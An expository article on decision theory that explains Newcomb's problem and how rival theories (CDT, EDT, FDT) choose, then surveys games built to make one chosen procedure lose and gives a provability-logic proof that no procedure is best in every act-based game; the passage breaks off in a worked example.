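# Games built to defeat one decision procedure, and how to tell them from fair tests of rationality

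## Decision procedures, predictors and the test of who ends up richer

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the outcome depends partly on things the agent does not know or control. Each rival theory amounts to a decision procedure, a fixed rule that takes a description of a situation and returns an act or a set of probabilities over acts. For any such procedure, someone can construct a game in which it does badly while some other procedure does well. Some decision theorists take a loss in such a game as evidence of a fault in the procedure, while others attribute it to the design of the game.

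In this literature, an agent is anything that runs a procedure: a person, a firm with a settled policy, or a computer program. The procedure need not be sensible. "Pick the option with the highest expected payoff" is a procedure once it comes with a way of calculating the expectation. "Pick the option whose name comes first in the alphabet" is also a procedure, foolish but definite. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the standard theories this way, as step-by-step rules that a person could follow scrupulously or an engineer could program into a machine.

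A game, or decision problem, is a rule that assigns payoffs to an agent. It is like a computer program that takes an agent as input and outputs a number, the agent's payoff. The simplest games take the agent's act and look up the payoff in a table, but a game can also run a copy of the agent beforehand to determine what it will do, or read the agent's code. To compare two decision procedures, one runs the same program on an agent that follows the first and on an agent that follows the second, then compares their payoffs.

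Many of the games that decision theorists disagree about include a predictor, who forecasts what the agent will do, often by simulating the agent, and sets the payoffs accordingly. The predictor is often called Omega in the literature.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the best-known game with a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast this choice. She put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She has since left. Her past forecasts were right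 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A simple argument for leaving the $1,000 behind compares expected payoffs. An agent who one-boxes finds the million 99 times in 100, so one-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. An agent who two-boxes finds it only when the predictor is wrong, 1 time in 100, so two-boxing has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

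One-boxing has the higher calculated value even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the general formulas. With a predictor of accuracy R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. By these formulas, one-boxing is worth more whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

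The predictor's accuracy must hold for this agent, whichever way she chooses, and not just for people in general. Neal illustrates this with a game-show story from Viger, Hefer and Viger. A contestant learns that the forecaster asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all of her fellow students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the closed box is almost certainly empty. The forecaster may be right about 99% of all contestants, but this contestant would gain nothing by taking one box, and the calculation above does not apply to her. Neal therefore makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the agent knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given either choice.

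The opposing argument, for taking both boxes, is that the predictor has left and the contents of the closed box are already fixed. If the million is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only the closed box brings $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only the closed box brings nothing. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Decision theorists say in such a case that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, because it does better in every possible state of the world.

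The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of a dominance argument that fails. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as already settled when studying makes it more likely. A dominance argument is sound only if the act does not affect which state obtains. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act does not cause the box to be full or empty, but the forecast links the act closely to the box's contents. Most of the dispute is over whether a non-causal link of this kind should count in deliberation.

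### How three kinds of theory choose

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Let p be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. Her choice cannot change the contents, so p is the same for both options. Two-boxing therefore has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher, whatever the value of p and however good the predictor is.

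If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected value conditional on her choosing it. Learning that she had taken one box would be excellent news about what is inside it. Her expected value is $990,000 if she takes one box and $11,000 if she takes both, so she takes one box.

The logical decision theories are a more recent family that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT and FDT). Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives their common principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." An accurate predictor has in effect already worked through the agent's procedure. An agent who follows one of these theories therefore asks what would happen if the procedure returned "one box" both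 in the predictor's model and in her own head, and she takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 when given 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. It would be odd to imagine one showing a different sum while the other stayed the same. They think a follower of CDT makes this mistake when she imagines changing her choice while the forecast stays the same. Their theory doesn't require a signal to travel back in time. Its weak spot is that agents must reason about what would be true if a fixed piece of mathematics had come out differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do that.

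Even CDT's verdict depends on how the predictor works. Neal thinks that moderate accuracy could come from ordinary statistics about groups of people, and that the right choice is then to take both boxes. He argues that nearly perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. If having a mind depends only on the right processing, whatever carries it out, then the simulation has experiences too, and an agent who is deliberating cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice causes the box to be filled or left empty. Neal therefore concludes that a follower of CDT who faces such a predictor should take one box. The rest of the literature mostly sets this possibility aside, and "CDT two-boxes" is short for "CDT two-boxes when the agent is sure that the prediction has already been made".

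### Comparing theories by their winnings

If arguments from first principles end in deadlock, one might compare decision theories by how much money their followers end up with. One-boxers have long made this point with the taunt "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" Yudkowsky and Soares compare the average utility one would expect agents to attain if they faced a problem repeatedly. (Utility measures how much an agent values an outcome; here dollars stand in for it.) In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT or FDT average about $990,000, while followers of CDT average about $11,000.

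The payoff test is attractive because it seems neutral between the theories. Counting money requires no opinion about causes or hypothetical choices, and all the agents, including followers of CDT, want the million. An appeal to dominance is not neutral. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, one act dominates another if it does better with certain other things held fixed, and the theories disagree about which things to hold fixed. Two-boxing dominates if we hold fixed the contents of the box, but one-boxing dominates if we instead hold fixed the match between forecast and act.

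Theories that one-box can also lose by this test. Arbital's introduction describes an infection that makes people fonder of cats. A vet has certified that a friendly cat is free of the infection, so petting it cannot make anyone ill, but doing so is evidence that a person is already infected. A follower of EDT leaves the cat alone to avoid the bad news. Followers of CDT and of the logical theories pet the cat and are no sicker for it, so EDT gets a lower payoff than CDT. The example is shakier than it looks, though, because if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would pet the cat, and petting could not be evidence of anything. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to a parallel case involving smoking and cancer, and they advise philosophers to stop using that case.

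Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander proposes comparing theories by the average payoff if a policy-maker could set everybody's decision theory to the one under test. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether changing people's theory would change the forecast. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, converting people from CDT to EDT would leave the forecasts unchanged, so the converts would each give up $1,000 and gain nothing. If the predictor picks up signs of the theory itself, conversion makes it more likely that the boxes are filled. Under Sjölander's condition, CDT comes out ahead if switching from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than the ratio of the small sum to the large one. With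 $1,000 and $1,000,000, that ratio is one in a thousand, so even a weak link between theory and forecast puts EDT ahead.

Treating the problem as a program with a slot for the agent settles this ambiguity. The predictor forecasts the choice of whatever agent fills the slot, so when someone swaps the agent's decision procedure, the forecast can change too. One-boxers then win Newcomb's problem, and few causal decision theorists dispute the arithmetic. They usually reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrational choice.

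### Why the test needs a restriction

Something like that reply must sometimes be right, even if one is suspicious of it. Suppose an agent has to choose between X and Y under one of two payoff rules. Under the first, she receives $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. Under the second, she receives $10 only if she chooses X because it comes before Y in the alphabet. She receives nothing if she chooses Y, or if she chooses X for any other reason, such as wanting the money.

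Under the first rule, a person who wants money and a person who chooses alphabetically both choose X, and both receive $10. Under the second, they both make the same choice, but the person who wants money gets nothing. If we took the payoff test at face value, we would have to rank choosing alphabetically above choosing what pays. That ranking is implausible, because an investor who chose alphabetically would put her savings into a company just because its name began with A.

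The first program runs the agent and checks only her output, while the second inspects her reasons. Under the second rule, then, no act available to the money-seeker would earn her the $10. She would have to have been a different sort of agent. Newcomb's problem at least appears different, since an agent who wants the million can take one box and be predictable in doing so.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the example to what they call alphabetical decision theory, the rule of always taking the option that comes first in the alphabet. They imagine a reliable predictor who rewards agents that follow this rule and punishes everyone else. The same construction works for any procedure. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to every follower of EDT, or fine every follower of CDT, or do the reverse. They conclude that no decision theory outperforms all the others in all settings. So if every game were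 admissible, every procedure would win some games and lose others, and the payoff test could not rank them.

The test therefore needs to restrict which games it uses. One option is to admit only games that pay agents for what they do, regardless of how they decided to do it. This rules out a game that rewards agents for choosing by alphabetical order. It is less clear whether it rules out games with a predictor, who pays for an act she has forecast but not yet seen. The restriction also admits games whose author chose the winning act because one particular procedure would not choose it. Followers of that procedure lose because of how they acted, so the restriction does not settle which losses should count against a procedure.

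## How to build a game that a chosen procedure loses

The builder of a targeted game writes its rules using a description of one particular decision procedure, called the victim. She wants followers of the victim to end up poorer than followers of some rival procedure in the same game. A game that pays everyone nothing would fail, because it gives nobody a reason to prefer the rival. The literature contains four ways to produce this relative loss. They differ in how much the builder must know about the victim, and only two require her to find out who is playing.

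### Recognising the victim's code

The crudest method is to pay the player according to which decision procedure she uses. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (drnickbone, 2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a game, called Discrimination. Omega offers the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. Box A always contains $1,000. Box B contains nothing if Omega detects that the player uses TDT, one of the logical decision theories, and $1,000,000 if she uses anything else. A player who uses TDT can therefore get at most $1,000, while any other player can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

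To set this up, the builder needs a reliable way to tell whether a player follows TDT, but she doesn't need to know what TDT recommends in this game or any other. The payoff depends on which theory the player follows as well as on what the player does. If a follower of TDT and a follower of CDT both take both boxes, their payoffs differ by a million dollars. An extensional game pays the same to any two agents who perform the same act, whatever their code or reasons, so Discrimination is not extensional.

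The trick also works between two players in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

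Game theorists have studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are computer programs, and each reads the other's source code before choosing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines an opponent that cooperates with every program except one, X. Against this opponent, X gets at most 1. Any other program gets 2 if it cooperates and 3 if it defects, so even a program that defects against everyone outscores X. The builder can put any program in X's place, so no program does as well as possible against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues add that the punished feature can be any arbitrary property of the code. For example, an opponent could defect against all programs longer than a thousand lines.

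Comparing code character by character is an easy way to recognize a program, but small changes to the code make the test fail. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and two CliqueBots that encode programs differently defect against each other. A victim could escape detection by changing a comment in its code, a remark for human readers that normally has no effect when the program runs. The builder might prefer to catch every program that behaves like TDT, however it is written. But Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no mechanical test can identify such behavior correctly for every program.

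She may also see only part of the code, or none of it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. With full transparency, the belief assigns all its probability to the right program, and with no transparency, it is the same whoever the opponent is. A program can then reward or punish its opponent only for differences that show up in the belief, so if X and a rival produce the same belief, no opponent can single out X.

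### Paying for the opposite of the victim's choice

A builder can avoid having to recognize the player's decision procedure by making a game that ignores who is playing. She works out what the target procedure would choose in that game and gives a different choice a higher payoff. An extensional game of this type is called an evil problem in the literature.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version that can be built against any decision theory. XDT stands for whichever theory the builder wants to defeat, and the game is called DP(XDT). She can set it up in four steps.

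1. She writes a description of the game. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this game, and contains $2,000 if XDT does not. The player must take one box and may not take both.
2. She applies XDT to the description and notes which boxes it permits.
3. She fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, as the description requires.
4. She lets in any agent at all, tells her the rule, and lets her choose.

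| | XDT permits taking the opaque box | XDT permits only the transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the transparent box | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Player takes the opaque box | $0 | $2,000 |

Suppose XDT recommends the opaque box and nothing else. The box is then empty, so a follower of XDT leaves with $0, while a rival who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. Now suppose XDT recommends only the transparent box. Its follower gets $1,000, but the opaque box contains $2,000, and a rival who takes it gets the larger sum. The rival in both cases follows a theory that Skalse calls YDT, which simply reverses XDT's recommendation. XDT ends $1,000 behind YDT whichever single box it recommends. (If XDT permits either box, the opaque box is again empty, and the result depends on how its followers pick.)

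XDT does better by recommending the transparent box, which brings its followers $1,000 instead of nothing. But a follower who understands the game then knows that the other box contains $2,000, and she leaves it there. If XDT had allowed her to take that box, it would have been empty.

The builder can carry out these steps in order even though the rule refers to XDT's verdict on the game that contains the rule. The description given to XDT does not state outright whether the box is full, so she can obtain the verdict before she fills the box or leaves it empty. XDT must return a verdict for this to work, and Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act. This excludes simple ratificationism, which permits only acts that an agent would still favour after learning that she had chosen them, because some games offer no such act. A formal logic can express the self-reference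 exactly, and the existence of games built this way then becomes a theorem.

The builder must know XDT well enough to compute its output. Skalse considers this a modest requirement, because the output must presumably be computable if a decision maker can use the theory. Newcomb's problem is more demanding because it requires accurate forecasts of whoever is playing. If a theory's recommendations depend on the agent's prior (the probabilities the agent starts with), the builder must also know that prior and make the contents of the box depend on what the theory permits to agents who have it. The builder can target any procedure that runs on an ordinary computer if she has enough time and memory to run it herself, but she can't target an imaginary agent who could compute things that no ordinary computer can.

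She does not need to know who will play. Followers of XDT and YDT find the same boxes with the same contents, and the opaque box is worth the same to both. Skalse distinguishes several senses in which two agents can face the same game, but the two situations are physically identical.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a simpler game built the same way. The builder keeps a copy of Fiona, their imaginary follower of functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT might win. Yudkowsky and Soares find this intuitively unfair to Fiona, even though anybody could perform the punished act.

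### Simulating the victim beforehand

The game drnickbone calls Problem 1 is Newcomb's problem with one change. Before the player enters, Omega simulates an agent who runs TDT and faces this same problem. Omega fills box B only if the simulated agent takes B alone. Omega tells the player all of this except what the simulated agent did.

Problem 1 differs from Newcomb's problem in that the forecast is about TDT, whoever the player is. A follower of TDT treats the simulated choice as tied to her own, so she reasons as in Newcomb's problem and takes only B, for $1,000,000. A follower of any other theory can reconstruct this reasoning, conclude that B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. TDT again ends $1,000 behind, and drnickbone points out that box A could contain anything up to $1,000,000 without changing TDT's choice, so a rival could get up to twice as much.

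The payoff table is the same as in Newcomb's problem, except that the simulated agent's choice replaces the prediction. A TDT agent's choice always matches the simulation's, so she can reach only two of the four cells, and she picks the better one by taking one box for $1,000,000. The simulated agent also takes one box, so the box is already full for everyone else, and they can choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000.

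The simulated agent also hears Omega's announcement. If it is true for her too, Omega must have run an earlier simulation, and another before that, without end. Omega can avoid this regress by announcing that the player is either inside such a simulation or playing after it. A TDT agent cannot tell which, but a CDT agent who knows she follows CDT can tell that she is outside the simulation, because Omega simulated only TDT.

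The builder needs a working copy of TDT and the means to run it. The payoff depends on the player's choice and the simulated agent's choice, and the simulated agent's choice is the same for every player. drnickbone later clarified that Omega never reduces the money in a box in response to seeing that the player runs TDT.

A commenter on drnickbone's post objected that the game still discriminates against TDT, though less openly. If the player runs TDT, the contents of the boxes vary with her choice so that she can never get both prizes, but if she runs anything else, both boxes are full. The commenter imagined a theory called TDT-prime that would take both boxes and win, even though it differs from TDT only in some irrelevant detail that keeps Omega from recognising it as a duplicate.

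Others replied that Omega simply simulates TDT and fills the boxes, without trying to recognise anybody, so the only question is whether TDT-prime can separate its own choice from the simulated one. One contributor worked this out with two programs, Alice and Bob, which both run TDT and differ only in a code comment that gives the program's name. Each can read its own code, and Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice finds that the simulated code is identical to its own, so it takes only B and receives $1,000,000. Bob finds that the simulation was of Alice reading Alice's code, which differs from its own. Bob can therefore predict that the simulation took only B, take both boxes, and receive $1,001,000.

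This reply seems to create a problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where programs that separate themselves from their near-copies over a comment may behave like CliqueBots and refuse to cooperate with each other. The contributor answered that the two games differ in their symmetry. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each read a program that matches their own except for a comment. Both run the same procedure on what amounts to the same input, so they make the same choice, and they do better if that choice is to cooperate. In Problem 1, Alice reads an exact match and Bob does not.

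Bob gets more than Alice because he also takes box A. If he took only B, the two would receive the same amount, so TDT-prime does not show that Omega pays players according to who they are. Identity still matters, but through the player's reasoning about which other choices are tied to hers. A difference in code helps only if the procedure uses it. As another commenter noted, a version of TDT that merely converted every sum into yen before deciding should still be able to prove that its choices always agree with the simulation's, and it would have to take only B.

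The escape is narrow, because Bob wins when Omega simulates Alice but loses when Omega simulates him. In a follow-up post, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*, drnickbone gives the general strategy, in which an agent takes both boxes if it can prove that it is not the simulated agent and otherwise takes only B. To apply it, an agent must compare its program, beliefs, values, already proved theorems, and limits on time and memory with those of the simulated agent. Omega can also withhold the code and announce only that it drew the simulated agent at random from a list of agents that run TDT. None of them can then prove that it is not the simulated one, so they all take only B, and a follower of CDT finishes $1,000 ahead of each of them.

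*Sneaky Strategies for TDT* also gives a variant whose rules do not mention TDT. Omega picks an agent at random from a mixed population, simulates it, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes only B. Let p be the share of the population that runs TDT, and q the share of other agents who take only B.

- If TDT recommends taking only B, its followers expect (p + q) × $1,000,000.
- If TDT recommends taking both, its followers expect q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

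Followers of TDT do better by taking only B whenever p exceeds one in a thousand, so TDT recommends doing that. A player whose choice is not tied to TDT's can then take both boxes and expect (p + q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more than a follower of TDT expects.

Suppose half the population runs TDT and the other half runs CDT. TDT's followers then expect $500,000 and CDT's expect $501,000. It seems hard to call this game unfair to TDT, since Omega is equally likely to simulate either theory. But CDT's lead is poor evidence in its favour. If CDT also recommended taking only B, the box would always be full and everyone would receive $1,000,000. CDT's recommendation therefore costs each person about $500,000 on average, far more than the $1,000 gap between the groups. A commenter on the original post concluded that CDT makes a mistake in this game and happens to lose less by it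 than TDT does.

### Punishing conduct in another game

A builder can also penalize an agent for what it would do in a different problem, even if that choice would be rational there. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the agent has nothing to decide. A mind reader pays it $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The program TrollBot, from Barasz and colleagues, does the same in the prisoner's dilemma. It uses a third program, DefectBot, which defects against everyone. When TrollBot meets an opponent, it ignores how that opponent will treat TrollBot. It looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and it cooperates only if such a proof exists. (The proof must start from Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can also state and prove facts about programs.)

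Cooperating with DefectBot is a mistake, because it pays 0 where defecting pays 1. TrollBot defects against any program that avoids this mistake, so such a program gets at most 1 from TrollBot. CooperateBot, which any defector can exploit because it cooperates with everyone, gets 2. A program that cooperated with DefectBot but defected against TrollBot would get 3. The game is not extensional, since two programs can both defect against TrollBot and receive different payoffs, 1 or 3, depending on how they treat DefectBot.

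Barasz and colleagues generalise the example to a class of programs they call modal agents. A modal agent chooses based only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. So no modal agent can treat two opponents differently if they provably behave alike towards everyone. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, and a builder limited to modal agents cannot punish a victim merely for how its code is worded.

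The builder can still punish any difference in behaviour. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents X and Y make different choices against some modal agent W, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. The idea behind TrollBot suggests how to build that agent. If X cooperates with W and Y defects, the builder writes a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, from sufficiently strong axioms, that its opponent cooperates with W. If X defects against W and Y cooperates, the program looks for a proof of defection instead. TrollBot is the case in which W is DefectBot.

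A game can punish a program for the behavior that makes it better than another program. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, is as hard to exploit as FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. A third program that cooperates only with programs it can prove cooperate with CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot and defect against PrudentBot because of this improvement.

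To punish players for what they do in another game, the builder must know how the victim acts in that game and be able to establish how each player acts there. TrollBot can do this by reading the player's code. A record of tests is weaker evidence because, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, if an opponent sees only how a program responds to certain test inputs, the program can change its response to every other input without detection. The threat of punishment then deters a program only if it cannot tell a test from the real game.

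### Every procedure loses some game, but no game defeats every procedure

Skalse's construction works for any theory substituted for XDT, so for every procedure there is a game in which some rival does better. This does not imply that there is a single game in which every procedure does worse than some rival. If a game has only finitely many possible payoffs, at least one procedure obtains the highest payoff that any procedure obtains, so no rival does better. In DP(XDT), YDT is such a procedure when XDT recommends a single box.

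YDT loses in turn in DP(YDT), the game built against it. Adding an exception to XDT doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose XDT+ agrees with XDT everywhere except in DP(XDT), where it takes the winning box. It then loses in DP(XDT+). Commenters on drnickbone's post compared this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent and mechanically checkable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unprovable. If that sentence is added as an axiom, the new set leaves another one unprovable. The comparison also holds in that no single sentence is unprovable from every set of axioms, just as no single game of this kind defeats every procedure.

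Targeting a different procedure sometimes requires a different design. If Omega simulates CDT instead of TDT in Problem 1, the simulated agent takes both boxes and Omega leaves B empty. No player can then do better than to take both boxes and collect $1,000, so followers of CDT, who do this, tie for first place. A builder who wants CDT to lose needs something like DP(CDT), in which the prize goes with the option CDT doesn't recommend.

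To make a chosen procedure do worse than others, a designer has to simulate that same procedure no matter who is playing. Simulating whoever is playing doesn't achieve this. One commenter described a game in which Omega simulates the player and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player did not choose. Every player whose choice Omega can reproduce gets nothing, so the game gives no reason to prefer one predictable procedure to another.

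Another commenter inferred that, although every procedure loses its own game, one procedure might still do best across the other games. Restricting the tests to extensional games would remove Discrimination, TrollBot and the opponent that refuses to cooperate with X, since all three depend on inspecting the player. An agent might also protect herself in those three games by concealing her code. Neither remedy works against DP(XDT) or Problem 1, where the builder never checks who is playing and needs only a description of the victim that the builder can run.

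## Proof that no procedure is best in every game that pays for acts alone

The game DP(XDT) fills its opaque box according to what XDT permits in DP(XDT) itself. Self-reference can make a definition fail, just as it prevents "This sentence is false" from being either true or false. A defender of XDT could reasonably ask whether DP(XDT) has the same defect and so is not a game. Answering her requires an exactly defined class of procedures and a proof that, for each procedure in the class, the game exists, the procedure does one definite thing in it, and some rival does better. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the work on program games with Barasz and colleagues, used provability logic to turn drnickbone's informal argument into a proof of this kind.

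### Statements about what arithmetic can prove

TrollBot looks for its proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms about numbers. Since one can encode a program as a number, PA can prove which act a program will choose.

Provability logic, called GL after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, adds one symbol, □ (a box), to the ordinary logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The formula □p means "PA proves that p". As usual, ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", ↔ means "if and only if", ⊤ is a trivial truth and ⊥ is a contradiction. So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

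The proof uses provability in place of what an agent can work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a unique and unproblematic meaning, unlike knowledge or necessity. A proof either exists or does not, so nobody has to judge what a clever reasoner would notice.

A statement can be true without having a proof. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Almost all mathematicians assume that PA is consistent, and if it is, ¬□⊥ is true while □¬□⊥ is false.

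*A primer on provability logic* explains why GL is convenient to work with. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form, so a reader can check a step in GL by asking whether the same step holds for PA. One half of this equivalence is Robert Solovay's completeness theorem of 1976, which the Encyclopedia.com entry *Provability Logic* calls the landmark result of the subject. If GL proves that two formulas are equivalent, either can replace the other anywhere, even inside a box. A computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although long formulas may require a lot of computation. Two of the researchers behind FairBot and PrudentBot wrote a program that calculates how such agents act against each other.

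### How the agent and the game can refer to each other

One can write Newcomb's problem as a short program that runs the agent twice, once to determine whether the closed box is filled and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. If the agent chose by running the game to find out what each act pays, the game would run the agent, which would run the game, and neither would finish. Barasz and colleagues describe the same regress between two programs that try to simulate each other.

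Fallenstein's set-up avoids the regress by letting the game run the agent while limiting the agent to asking what PA proves about the game. Asking whether a proof about a program exists does not require running the program, just as one can prove that a calculation will result in an even number without carrying it out.

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, although it might seem that both could fail to find a proof and defect. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. By FairBot's definition, p ↔ □p, where □p means that PA proves p. Löb's theorem says that if PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p. PA proves □p → p from FairBot's definition, so it also proves p, and the copies cooperate.

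The fixed-point theorem extends this to other self-referring definitions. Let A(p) be any formula in which the letter p occurs only inside boxes. Then there is a formula B, without p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B), and any other formula with this property is provably equivalent to B. This means that if a sentence's definition mentions the sentence only through what PA can prove about it, the sentence exists and has one definite content.

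The Encyclopedia.com entry gives the example A(p) = ¬□p, or "PA does not prove this sentence". Its fixed point is ¬□⊥, so the sentence is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. The theorem needs the condition about boxes because without it, A(p) could be ¬p ("this sentence is false"), which has no fixed point, or p ("this sentence is true"), for which every sentence is a fixed point.

### Games and theories as lists of formulas

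A modal decision problem is a game written in this language. Suppose the agent has m possible acts and the game has n possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Let aᵢ stand for "the agent does act i", and write a for the whole list a₁, …, aₘ. The game is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), where Pⱼ(a) means that the agent receives the j-th best outcome. GL must prove that exactly one of these formulas is true. The letters in a are placeholders for the acts of any agent.

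A modal decision theory is a list T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where u₁, …, uₙ stand for "the best outcome occurs", "the second-best outcome occurs" and so on, and Tᵢ(u) means that the theory selects act i. Again, GL must prove that exactly one Tᵢ(u) is true. Every u must also be inside a box, which expresses the rule that an agent can only consult proofs about the game.

To find out what T does in the game P, we look for a list of statements A that satisfies

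A ↔ T(P(A)).

The agent's act is what T recommends when the outcomes are those that act brings about. Every u in T is inside a box, so when the formulas of P replace the letters u, every mention of the agent's act is also inside a box. The version of the fixed-point theorem for several formulas then applies. Each modal theory therefore does one definite thing in each modal game and receives one definite outcome.

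The requirement that a game pay for acts alone now has an exact form. A modal game is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Under this condition, two agents that act alike receive the same outcome. Any game whose formulas have no letter a inside a box satisfies the condition, because ordinary logic is then enough to prove it.

A simple game that fails the extensionality condition gives its best outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes the left of two boxes. Suppose Carol always takes the left box, and Dan takes it if and only if PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, both take the left box. PA proves that Carol does, but to prove that Dan does it would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do, so only Carol receives the best outcome. The rule for swapping equivalent formulas does not help Dan, because it applies only when GL proves that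 the two agents act alike, and GL cannot prove that here. A predictor who relies on proofs can break extensionality in the same way, and for some pairs of games with such predictors, no modal theory wins both.

### The proof with two acts

With two acts, a single letter can represent the agent's choice. Let a mean "the agent takes the left box" and ¬a mean she takes the right one. Let u mean "the agent gets the best outcome", say $2,000, and ¬u mean she gets the second best, say $1,000. A game is then a single formula P(a) that specifies when the agent gets the $2,000, and a theory is a single formula T(u) that specifies when she takes the left box.

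Given any theory T, the builder proceeds in three steps.

1. She writes a payoff rule with two slots, F(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b). It gives the best outcome if and only if a and b differ.
2. She finds a sentence B such that GL proves B ↔ T(F(B, B)). The fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one, because T keeps u inside boxes.
3. She puts B in the second slot and leaves the first one open for the player. The game is P(a) = ¬(a ↔ B).

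| | T takes left (B is true) | T takes right (B is false) |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes left | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Player takes right | $2,000 | $1,000 |

The builder must show that B is T's act in this game. That act is the solution A of A ↔ T(P(A)), which is unique up to provable equivalence. Substituting B for A in P(A) gives ¬(B ↔ B), which is the same formula as F(B, B). By Step 2, B is equivalent to T(F(B, B)), so B is a solution and therefore T's act.

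The letter a occurs once in P(a), outside any box, so the game is provably extensional. B may contain boxes, but it is the same sentence for every player. When T plays, the best outcome would require ¬(B ↔ B), which is a contradiction, so T gets $1,000. The rival T′ is the theory whose formula is ¬B. This formula does not contain u, so it trivially meets the condition that every u be inside a box. When T′ plays, the best outcome requires ¬(¬B ↔ B), which is always true, so T′ gets $2,000.

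Because the solution is unique, a modal theory always settles what its followers do, and T cannot have a second way of behaving in which it wins. A rule that breaks the condition on boxes can leave this unsettled. One such rule is T(u) = u, or "take the left box if and only if you will get the best outcome". Step 2 makes B false, so the left box pays $2,000 and the right box pays $1,000. An agent who takes the left box obeys the rule because she gets the best outcome, and an agent who takes the right box obeys it because she does not. Since the rule allows either choice, the game cannot be used to show that its followers lose.

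### A worked example

We can find B more quickly by noting that ¬(B ↔ B) is a contradiction for any sentence B, so GL lets us replace it with ⊥. Step 2 then becomes B ↔ T(⊥). T therefore does in its own evil problem whatever it does when GL proves that it will miss the best outcome.

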